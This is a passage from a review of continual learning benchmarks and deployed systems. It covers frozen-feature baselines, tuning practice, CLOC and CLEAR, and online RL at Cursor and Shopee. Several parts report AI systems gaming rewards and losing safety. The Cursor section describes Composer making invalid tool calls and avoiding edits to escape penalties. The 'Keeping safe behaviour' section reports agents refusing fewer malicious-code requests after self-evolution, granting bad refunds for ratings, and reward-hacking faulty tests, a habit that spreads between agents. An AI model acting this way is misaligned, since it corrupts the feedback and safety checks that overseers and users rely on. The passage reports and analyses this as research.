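The 33.0% joint-training accuracy comes from a network trained with only one pass over the data. RanDumb reaches 87% of that figure, but this doesn't show that random features are nearly as good as learned ones, because joint training with many passes reached 68.6% in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment. RanDumb's advantage also shrinks or disappears under looser test rules. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb scores 61.2% on CIFAR-10, ahead of RanDumb's 55.6%. RanDumb's results show that networks learn poor features from a single pass with little or no memory, and Prabhu and colleagues limit their claim to roughly those conditions.

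### Starting from a pre-trained network

A large pre-trained network already provides good features, so the random formula is unnecessary. Prabhu and colleagues put the same classifier on top of a frozen network trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stream began with two classes and then added one at a time. On CIFAR-100 the classifier scored 86.8%, the same as SLCA, a specialised method that keeps training the network. Joint training scored 93.8%. On photographs of car models, the classifier with the frozen network scored 67.1% and SLCA scored 18.2%.

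Several popular methods that train small extra inputs (prompts) to steer a frozen network collapsed on this stream. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that prompts trained to separate only two classes are of little use for the rest. These methods do much better with ten tasks of ten classes, but so does the simple alternative. Janson and colleagues (2022) compared each image with the mean frozen features of each class, without even a covariance matrix, and got 88.5% on CIFAR-100, better than most specialised methods that started from the same network.

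Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, tried several networks pre-trained on ImageNet. In the task-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, they froze each network and trained a separate final layer for each task. The best result was 79.5%, while the best published score they found was 63.3%. They point out that this method isn't continual learning, since no task uses anything changed by training on another.

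The class-incremental version was harder because all the classes share one final layer, and training on new classes lowers the probabilities of the old ones. The best frozen network reached only 51.0% without replay and 69.6% with simple replay. So freezing the features doesn't prevent forgetting if the final layer keeps training in the ordinary way. Class means avoid this problem because updating the mean for lions doesn't change the mean for bicycles.

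The pre-trained networks had probably learned much of this in advance. Galashov and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the pre-training and test images overlap. When they chose tasks less similar to ImageNet, pre-training still usually helped, but a network trained from scratch did better on one of them, finding the position of a simple drawn shape.

Testing the model before the stream begins is one way to measure the head start. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) does this with CLIP, a model that can label pictures from written class names without training on those classes. Only an improvement on that first score can count as learning from the stream.

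Another way is to prepare the model on different classes from those it later learns. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, prepare a model on handwritten letters, freeze it, and then give it a stream of digits, which it learns only by adding labelled examples to its input. They didn't have enough chest X-ray data to separate the diseases between the two stages, so they could only make sure that no image appeared in both. They also point out that a class mean, being a single average, can't represent a class that looks different in different settings, such as a disease imaged on different hospitals' scanners.

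Recent results mostly support the frozen baselines. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) found that class means from a much smaller frozen network slightly beat a specialised method on CIFAR-10 and clearly beat it on a set of object videos, but lost on CIFAR-100. For networks that start from random weights, *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) cites analyses with a similar result, that features learned on the first tasks alone were as good as those of the finished model.

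*Pruned Adaptation Modules* (Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren, 2026) is the strongest apparent counterexample. Its method freezes most of a pre-trained network and trains a small new last block for each task. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, it scored 93.8%, compared with 86.0% for the best rival and 81.3% for class means on frozen features. Learning features during the stream therefore appears to help.

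However, the method uses one block for each batch of test images, choosing the one that gives the most confident answers on average. If every batch mixed images from twenty tasks, one block could hardly classify 94% of them correctly, so each batch presumably held images from a single task. Identifying the task is the hard part of class-incremental learning, and pooling evidence from dozens of images makes it far easier. A fair comparison would require each method to classify one image at a time.

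### Tuning on the whole stream

Every method has settings that the experimenter chooses, such as the size of each weight change or the strength of a penalty. Experimenters usually run the whole stream many times with different settings and keep the best ones, but a learner in use receives its stream only once. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) also lists several well-known papers in which the settings were chosen directly on the test images.

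Hyperparameter settings can affect scores more than the choice of method. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, found that iCaRL scored 54.3% on class-incremental CIFAR-100 with tuned settings and 11.5% with defaults. An experimenter who tuned a new method but ran iCaRL on the defaults could report a large lead that came only from the tuning.

A more realistic alternative is to tune the settings on the first task and keep them for the rest. With ninety combinations of settings and ten tasks, this takes about 100 rounds of training instead of about 900. Lee and colleagues tried it on five replay methods. In class-incremental tests it lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, although one method lost 3.9 points on a reduced version of ImageNet. They expected larger losses when tasks differed in size and difficulty, but the average loss there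 was also 0.4 points.

In a harder test, Cha and Cho chose each method's settings on one set of classes and then ran it on different classes, keeping the number and size of the tasks the same. For example, they tuned on fifty classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on the other fifty. Across more than 8,000 experiments, many newer methods lost their lead. Three with small reported improvements over DER mostly scored below it, and one of these sometimes failed to train. iCaRL usually did worse than plain replay. Among methods that use pre-trained networks, the newest often scored below an older one.

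These findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues show that established replay methods can be tuned well without access to the whole stream in advance. Cha and Cho show that a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another, especially for recent methods with small leads. *SPARS* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, where methods that do well on CIFAR-10 don't necessarily do well on a dataset with more classes and fewer images per class.

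### Weak methods or weak tests?

One partial defence of split tests is that comparisons with GDumb and RanDumb exposed weak specialised methods, as a good test should. On the twenty-task version of CIFAR-100, GDumb scored far below the better specialised methods, so this test can clearly distinguish them.

When a simple method matches specialised ones, the gap in accuracy between it and joint training from the same starting point helps show whether the test or the methods are at fault. In the one-class-at-a-time test on MNIST there is no gap, so a new method has no room to improve. On CIFAR-10 the gap is almost 19 points, so it is fair to blame the methods for not closing it. With pre-trained networks, the gap is 7 points on CIFAR-100 but almost 29 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. Prabhu and colleagues argue that the standard tests are too restrictive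 for studying how networks learn features. Their evidence is good for single-pass streams with few stored images, and weaker elsewhere.

Another reply is that tight memory limits are realistic, and some are. Besides legal limits on keeping data, Konaté and colleagues mention company rules that make data expire and suppliers who deliver a trained network without its training data. But these are reasons not to keep images, which is different from having little memory. RanDumb stores no images, yet its 25,000 by 25,000 covariance matrix takes up about 1.25 gigabytes at four bytes per number, even if only half is stored because the matrix is symmetric. That is roughly eight times the size of the CIFAR-100 training set, so a small device with no privacy restrictions would do better to keep all the images.

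Prabhu and colleagues suggest limiting computation instead of memory. Such a rule would favour different methods depending on how often the learner has to make predictions. GDumb took about a minute to train for one test on an ordinary graphics card. That is fast enough for a system updated once a night, but a robot that had to retrain from scratch after every new object would spend most of its time waiting for training to finish.

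## What learning in real use requires

Prabhu and colleagues' proposal to limit computation instead of memory would change most of the field's experiments. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled up to 20 papers from each of four machine learning conferences in 2022 and 2023, choosing among those with words such as "continual" or "forgetting" in the title. Of the 77 papers sampled, all but three limited the number of training examples the learner could store, and most allowed none. More than half didn't mention how much computation they used, and only five set a computing budget or tried to minimise computation.

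Prices suggest that benchmarks should limit computation more strictly than storage. Verwimp and colleagues cite a calculation that storing the standard ImageNet collection costs 66 cents a month, while training one network on it costs about $500, enough to pay for 63 years of storage. Deleting the images doesn't fully protect privacy either, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from trained networks. Limiting computation is hard partly because the field has no agreed way to measure it. Counting training steps works only if every method uses the same network, and counting weights ignores how long the training runs.

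### Five uses and what is scarce in each

Verwimp and colleagues describe five problems that they think nobody can solve without continual learning. The limits differ from one to the next:

- Model editing means correcting a mistake or an outdated fact, such as the name of a head of government, without disturbing other answers. Computing time is scarce, while the old data is often still available. The hard part is leaving everything else alone. In one experiment, researchers updated a language model trained on news up to 2017 with articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years but rose by 5% on the earlier ones. With every year weighted equally, the update made the model worse.
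- Personalisation and specialisation adapt a general model to one person or profession. Computing time is again the main limit, joined by memory if the training happens on the user's own device. The model has to improve on the new material and keep its general ability. In a speech recognition experiment, special words such as family names and medical terms made up less than 1% of the total. At exactly 1%, a loss of 0.3 points on ordinary words would cancel a gain of 30 points on the special ones.
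- On-device learning takes place on something like a robot vacuum cleaner, which has to adapt to a particular home without sending pictures of it to the manufacturer. Memory, computing power and labels are all scarce, and the aim is the best accuracy within those limits.
- Faster retraining reverses the usual problem. The accuracy is fixed in advance, because the updated network has to match one trained from scratch on all the data, and the cost of getting there has to fall. At least one method has cut training time about tenfold with similar accuracy.
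- Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards for its actions. Experience is expensive to collect, so agents commonly store millions of past steps, and few researchers worry about the storage. Agents need to learn faster and to reuse what they learned on earlier tasks.

Split CIFAR-100 with a small memory comes closest to on-device learning, but the match is still poor. A vacuum cleaner could hardly run iCaRL's 70 passes through the data, and its owner won't label 500 pictures of each object. The list is an argument for changing research priorities, however, and doesn't show how common each use is.

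Factories have a similar problem with labels. *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) reviews systems that use sensor readings to predict when a machine will need repair. Machines work properly most of the time, so there are few examples of failures. Conditions also change after deployment, and a model trained on the old conditions may miss a fault. Hurtado and colleagues blame the small number of practical applications on unrealistic benchmarks, which are often random splits of known datasets. They want a maintenance benchmark to include several data distributions, and mention public records of hard drive failures that cover many drive models.

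### Systems that learn in service

Some commercial systems already learn from their users. One is Tab, a model in Cursor's code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The version they describe came out on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

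The feedback is much poorer than a correct label. Cursor learns whether the user accepted a suggestion, but a rejection doesn't reveal what the right edit would have been, and there is no response at all when the model shows nothing. The company converts the responses into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

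0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. In actual use, the reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The training method works only with responses to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

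Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit.
2. Convert the responses into rewards and adjust all the model's weights.
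3. Run the new version on a set of fixed tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
4. Release it if the results are good.

The company also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

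In the same cycle, Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties, neither of which would be possible with a fixed set of labelled photographs. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because then the failure didn't count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures. It caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

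All these figures come from the company that sells the product. It hasn't published a comparison with slower updates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the short update cycle.

Online shops have to keep up with changes in their products and customers. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation system at the shopping company Shopee that trains on new customer behaviour every day. Customers return at irregular intervals, so a browsing history can jump from bicycle gear to trousers, and a model that treats each item as a clue to the next will learn false connections. The Shopee system leaves out such unrelated pairs. It also uses two sets of weights. One set learns patterns of behaviour and is updated daily. The other uses those patterns to predict outcomes such as clicks, but training it can't change the first set.

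Wang and colleagues compared this design with several alternatives on 90 days of data from the live service. A model with frozen patterns gradually went out of date, and replay made the model fit old behaviour that no longer applied. In split image tests, by contrast, replay is usually among the best methods. A shop needs to predict what customers wanted three months ago only if they want it again. In an A/B test on Shopee's homepage search, the new system raised the value of goods sold per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue by 1.53%.

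For the release check in *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026), engineers trained an addition to an existing recommender for seven days, using each day's new data. They then compared the recommender with and without the addition for another seven days on 1% of users' live traffic, while continuing the daily updates. A check like this can show whether the addition is worth having, but it doesn't replace Composer's tests of every new version, because a later update could still go wrong.

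The accuracy matrix is hard to apply to such services, because nobody can say where one task ends and the next begins. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose a simpler comparison. They train one model on an earlier period and another on both periods, then test both models on each period. The change in score on the earlier period measures stability, and the improvement on the later period measures plasticity.

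They tried this with two years of book reviews, giving half the books in the second year new identities to force a change. The score was the share of users for whom a held-out book appeared among the model's top 20 recommendations. For two of the three algorithms, adding the second year's data improved predictions for the first year, by as much as 3.8 points. The algorithm that improved by 3.8 points gained only 18 points on the second year, compared with about 28 for the others. This suggests a trade-off between improving on the first year and learning the second, though the evidence comes from one small dataset. The updated model was also retrained on all the old data and had information from after the first year's test, so the experiment shows little about forgetting in a network that trains only on new data.

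### From images to 3D scenes

Companies seldom compare the standard academic methods side by side. *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?* (Kontogianni, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares them on 3D scans, mostly of rooms. Its benchmark, OCL-3DSS, tests semantic segmentation, which means labeling each point in a scan as, for example, wall or chair. A household robot could use this to find its way around.

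Earlier tests of continual segmentation usually trained a network on most of the classes together and then added a few more. In one layout, the network learned 19 of 20 classes at the start, leaving a single class to add. Kontogianni and colleagues made the stream much longer:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Train on one class at a time. On ScanNet, a collection with 1,201 training scans of indoor scenes, this gives 20 tasks. The scans stay complete, but only points of the current class have labels.
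3. Go through each task's scans once. Rare classes appear in few scans, so repeat those scans until every task has 1,201.
4. After each task, test the network on all the classes so far.

The score for a class is its intersection over union, which penalises both missed points and false ones. Suppose a scan has 100 chair points, and the network labels 80 points as chair, 60 of them correctly. The correct points number 60, and the points that either are chair or received that label number 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the score is 60/120 = 50%. The results below are averages over all the classes so far, in percent:

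| Method | Share of data stored | After 3 classes | After 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | None | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Distillation | None | 41.2 | 7.8 |
| Replay, 50 scans per class | 4.1% | 29.6 | 17.0 |
| Replay, 400 scans per class | 32.8% | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | All | – | 66.4 |

Distillation performs almost as well as the largest replay memory after three classes but has nearly collapsed after twenty. A benchmark with only a few tasks would have missed this decline. Distillation had already fallen far behind iCaRL on Split CIFAR-100 when Rebuffi and colleagues used many small tasks. The 3D results support that version of the image test over versions with a few large tasks.

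Forgetting explains only part of the low scores. Distillation scored zero on most classes even right after training on them, and kept only a few common ones such as walls and floors. Joint training also went through every class's labels 25 times, while the continual learners generally went through them once. Some of the 24-point gap between joint training and the best replay method must therefore come from learning too little initially.

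The ranking changed on SemanticKITTI, a collection of outdoor laser scans. After nine classes, distillation scored 49.1% without storing any data, close to the best replay score of 52.5%. Joint training scored 67.4%. Kontogianni and colleagues point out that most of the classes appear in every outdoor scene. When the network trains on a new class, roads and buildings are still in view, so distillation can use the network's earlier predictions about them to reduce forgetting. A bathtub, by contrast, is absent from most indoor scans. Stored data can therefore matter much less when old classes keep reappearing, even without labels.

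OCL-3DSS is more demanding than earlier segmentation tests, but it isn't clearly more realistic in every way. A robot maker would probably start with a pre-trained network, and would have no reason to train it on every wall before showing it any floors. Kontogianni and colleagues accept that starting from random weights may seem less realistic, but do so to get a longer stream. Their results are good evidence that methods can appear to work on a short stream and fail on a long, single-pass one, but weaker evidence of how a robot would perform in a house.

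Later work has not settled the matter. *CFSSeg* (2024) computes the final weights with a formula, so the order of the new classes makes no difference, much as with RanDumb's averages. On the kind of stream that Kontogianni and colleagues criticised, with eight classes at the start and one added at a time, it scored 51.3% on the original classes and 30.7% on the new ones. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) found that networks pre-trained without labels did better than others on laser scans before the stream began, but lost that advantage when they had to go on learning. No type of pre-training was consistently best.

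The five benchmarks in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) use medical scans and driving scenes. The network first trains on a large dataset, then gets only five or ten labelled examples of each new class, while the source of the images also changes, for instance from CT to MRI scans. Some of the driving classes return later. These conditions are closer to what a hospital or a car maker would face, but they are less controlled than a split test, so failures are harder to explain.

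### Keeping safe behaviour

A system can also become more dangerous while keeping its accuracy on every old task. A coding assistant that refuses to write malware should still refuse after it gets better at fixing bugs. A benchmark that scores only bug fixing would not detect whether the assistant had stopped refusing.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such losses in agents that improve through their own experience. One coding agent spent three rounds on a benchmark of software problems and wrote down useful strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so freezing them would not have prevented the loss.

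Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The experiment doesn't show exactly what was wrong with the strategies. A fairer comparison would have given the agent an equally long text about programming that didn't come from its own experience, since any such text might make it more willing to write code.

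Changes to the weights had a similar effect. The models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems all became less safe. Shao and colleagues report that safety can fall even when the training material contains nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the process for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, the decline was gradual. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

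Safety also fell when a program redesigned how an agent works. The program searched over 20 rounds for the procedure that solved the most coding problems. The best one produced three answers and combined them. With this procedure, the agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to favor more detailed answers. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised refusals to 13.1%.

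Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds but had become much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the drop in safety is uncertain, but a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

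They also wrote 40 cases by hand in which past ratings favoured an action that was bad for the user or the business. Across seven models, the agents took the bad action 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. These cases show that a misleading record can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

Some of the paper's other high figures measure a different problem. For example, agents that made a software tool and later reused it acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This figure has no earlier, safer score to compare it with, so it is evidence of careless programming rather than of safety lost through learning.

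Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, again without changing any weights. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade the agent to work around the tests and allowed it to stop and report the fault. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

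Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, and 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, compared with 94% when it held a cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but not enough. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

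To see whether the habit would carry over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. The table shows how many cheated on it:

| How the second problem arrived | First record held an accepted cheat | First record was empty |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| To a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The effect was large within a conversation and mostly disappeared when only the notes remained. It was absent in a larger experiment with networks of 256 agents. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, reaching 30% of agents in networks without warnings, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid's summary that cheating generalises to new tasks is therefore true only under some conditions. The results fit better with agents following an example while it is in view than with agents acquiring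 a lasting habit.

This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that written strategies cut refusals almost in half. The two experiments used different models and tested different behaviour, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that the effect of a memory depends on what the agent writes down. A useful next experiment would be to store the same experiences as full transcripts, short notes and general strategies, and compare the agents' behaviour on identical new tasks.

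The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but it was the only model from its developer in the study. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

Continual learning benchmarks could meet this need by running the same safety tests after every stage of a stream, both on the system with its accumulated experience and on a fresh copy. The difference between their scores would be a safety version of gain. Shao and colleagues recommend running such tests before any change an agent makes to itself takes effect, and keeping a saved version to restore if the agent fails. Cursor could add these tests to the checks it already runs before each release of Composer.

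## Photographs in the order they were taken: CLOC and CLEAR

Outsiders can't rerun Cursor's or Shopee's systems to compare methods on them. Collections of dated photographs are a partial substitute because anyone can replay them in order, and the changes in the data come from what people photographed and shared over the years rather than from a random draw.

### CLOC: guess the place, then learn the answer

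*Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) introduces CLOC (Continual Localization), a benchmark built from 39 million photographs covering nine years of the photo-sharing site Flickr. Each photograph comes with a date and a location. The learner has to identify which of 712 places a photograph shows, and the location data provides the correct answers, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

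The stream has no tasks. It repeats four steps:

1. A small batch of new photographs arrives.
2. The learner predicts the place for each one.
3. The experimenter reveals the right answers and records the score.
4. The learner trains on the batch, usually mixed with stored earlier photographs.

The learner is tested on each photograph before training on it. Data-stream researchers call this test-then-train or prequential evaluation, according to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026).

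CLOC has three measures. Average online accuracy is the share of correct predictions in step 2 over the whole stream. Backward transfer is accuracy on held-out photographs from earlier in the stream, and forward transfer is accuracy on held-out photographs from later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the names backward and forward transfer for differences between scores, but in CLOC both are accuracies.

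Cai and colleagues' main findings were that small batches worked better than large ones on such a stream, and that it helped to adjust the learning rate (the size of each weight change) and the amount of replay as the stream went on. Their method for adjusting the learning rate, PoLRS, trains three copies of the network, so it needs about three times as much computation.

### CLEAR: familiar things that change their looks

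Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, wanted to test whether a learner can keep up when the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. They chose ten classes that changed visibly between 2004 and 2014, including computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay (dressing up as fictional characters). During those years cameras moved into phones, and cosplayers moved on to new characters. Labelling millions of photographs by hand would have cost too much, so they let CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, do most of the searching:

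1. Take 7.8 million random photographs from the Flickr collection that CLOC also draws on. Sort them by upload date and cut them into 11 periods of about 700,000 each.
2. Write text descriptions of each class and have CLIP score how well every photograph matches them. In each period, keep the top 0.1%, and drop photographs that match more than one class.
3. Add an eleventh class, "background", from photographs that match none of the descriptions.
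4. Ask at least three paid online workers to check each image. About 20% of CLIP's choices were wrong.

This left 300 labelled photographs per class in each of ten periods, or 33,000 in all. An eleventh period, the earliest, has no labels, and researchers can use it for pre-training. Lin and colleagues estimate that the procedure cut the cost of labelling by 99%.

Photographs in the top 0.1% are those CLIP recognises most easily, so the selection probably leaves out odd or ambiguous examples and may understate how much the classes changed. This matters most when testing models like CLIP. *T-QPM* (2026), for example, evaluates a frozen vision-language model across CLEAR's ten periods, training only a small added part. A high score there may partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the photographs.

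### Testing on the next period

Most continual learning tests set aside a random sample of each task's data for testing. In CLEAR, that would mean, for example, training on 70% of the photographs from around 2006 and testing on the other 30%, which show the same models of laptop. A system in use would have to classify photographs of newer laptops, from 2007. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested each network on the period after the one it had just learned.

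They then went a step further. If all testing takes place on the next period, there is no need to set anything aside, and the learner can train on all of the current period's photographs. The table gives percentages correct, averaged over the periods:

| Method | Same period, training on 70% | Next period, training on 70% | Next period, training on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
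| Plain replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Distillation | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Plain replay on frozen pre-trained features | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

Testing on the same period raised scores for all methods, by 1.7 to 2.8 points for networks trained from scratch and by 0.5 to 1.2 points for those using pre-trained features. The order of the methods hardly changed. A random test sample would therefore have overstated how well a system would work next year, but it would still have been a good guide to which method to choose. In most cases, the extra training data available when testing on the next period more than made up for the difference. However, this version of the test leaves no unseen photographs from past periods, so it can't measure forgetting.

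The difference grows with time. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from the first period, and it scored 90% on photographs from that period and 82% on those from the tenth.

Models trained on CLEAR forgot little. With the 70% split, elastic weight consolidation averaged 76.5% on earlier periods and 76.6% on the current one. The same method did little better than ordinary training on the domain-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100. CLEAR's old and new photographs of buses have much in common, so learning the new ones does little damage to what the network knows about the old. GDumb starts again from scratch each time, so it doesn't benefit from earlier training and finishes about 10 points behind. CLEAR is therefore a reasonable test of how well a method keeps up with gradual change, but a weak test of how well it prevents forgetting.

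Pre-training made more difference than any of the continual learning methods. Lin and colleagues trained a network on the unlabelled photographs from the earliest period, froze it, and used each method to train only a final layer. Almost every method then scored between 89% and 92% on the next period. The pre-trained network was also larger than the ones trained from scratch, so pre-training may not account for all of the improvement.

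A model's score can fall on later periods because the data is harder, even if the model isn't out of date. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, give the example of American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, in which male and female students become harder to tell apart. They divide an old model's accuracy in a later year by the accuracy of a new model trained on that year. If the old model scores 54% and the new one 60%, the ratio is 0.9, so most of the difficulty lies in the data. If the new one scores 90%, the ratio is 0.6, so the old model is out of date.

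On satellite images, a network updated year by year kept at least 60% of the achievable accuracy for about five years on average, though that is a generous threshold. In CLEAR, harder photographs probably explain little of the fall in accuracy from 90% to 82%, because the same kind of classifier averaged about 91% when Lin and colleagues trained and tested it on photographs from the same period.

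All these figures depend on where the experimenter divides the stream. Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of photographs in each part, but *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that other valid divisions of a stream can change which method ranks highest.

### A stream that doesn't wait

CLOC's original procedure stops the stream while the learner trains, so a method that needs an hour per batch isn't penalized for being slow. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) object that a real service has to keep answering while its model trains. Their example is a system that checks 350,000 tweets a minute for hate speech. If it takes ten minutes to train on one minute's tweets, more than three million new ones arrive in the meantime, and an old version of the model has to classify them.

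In their version of CLOC, batches arrive at a fixed rate, and a slow method misses some of them. Suppose a batch arrives every second. One method trains on a batch in one second, and another takes two. The table shows what each has learned from when it has to make its predictions:

| Batch to predict | Fast method has trained on | Slow method has trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing |
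| 2 | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

The slow method still has to make predictions for batches 2 and 4, but it never trains on them, so it loses half its training data. The model it predicts with is also often a step out of date.

Ghunaim and colleagues assumed that plain replay could just keep up, and worked out the speed of every other method from the number of calculations it needs. With 40,000 stored photographs, the methods scored as follows:

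| Method | Computation, compared with plain replay | Average online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE, which changes how replayed images count | 1 | 19.4 |
| Distillation | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk, a penalty on weight changes | 2 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.6 |
| MIR, which picks the stored images most at risk of forgetting | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GSS, which keeps a varied set of stored images | 6 | 9.1 |

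The ranking follows cost almost exactly. PoLRS, which Cai and colleagues designed for this very stream, finishes behind distillation, a much older method.

More hardware could let a slow method keep up with the stream, so Ghunaim and colleagues also ran the stream slowly enough for each method to train on every batch. RWalk then beat plain replay, but plain replay was idle half the time. When they let it use the same amount of computation by training more, it again did best. With equal computation, it beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. MIR and GSS did worse than plain replay even when it had no extra training, so slowness only partly explains their poor results on this stream.

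The results depend on the assumption that plain replay trains exactly as fast as the photographs arrive. If they arrived six times more slowly, even GSS could train on all of them. But the basic rule is realistic. Cursor's Tab, for example, keeps making suggestions while the company prepares the next version. Newer work has adopted the rule too. *DuoCL* (2026) allows a fixed number of calculations per time step and scores the learner on every batch, including those it had to skip in training.

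### Scoring well without looking at the pictures

People often upload a whole set of holiday photographs at once, so if the last photograph came from Rome, the next one probably did too. A classifier can therefore guess where a photograph was taken from the locations of earlier ones, without using the image. Cai and colleagues knew this and included a "blind" classifier that ignores the images. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed how serious the problem is.

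Their blind classifier predicts the most common label among the last ten photographs. On CLOC it was right 17% of the time, while guessing at random among the 712 places would be right 0.14% of the time. On CGLM, a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time.

Four of the seven methods that Ghunaim and colleagues compared scored below 17%, so a blind classifier, which does not use the images, would have beaten them. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the blind classifier could use the label of the previous photograph, while the networks received labels in batches of 128.

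Neural networks can pick up the same shortcut by training only on the newest photographs. Hammoud and colleagues built a learner called OverAdapt to do exactly this. It uses a frozen pre-trained network and trains a final layer on the latest images. They compared it with a network that trains all its layers on a random selection of everything seen so far:

| Learner | CLOC, next photographs | CLOC, earlier photographs | CGLM, next photographs | CGLM, earlier photographs |
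|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 27 | 1 | 82 | 5 |
| Training on random past images | 14 | 18 | 34 | 42 |

OverAdapt scores far better on average online accuracy, but it has forgotten nearly everything, including what the places looked like. A researcher who reported only average online accuracy could mistake it for a breakthrough in rapid learning.

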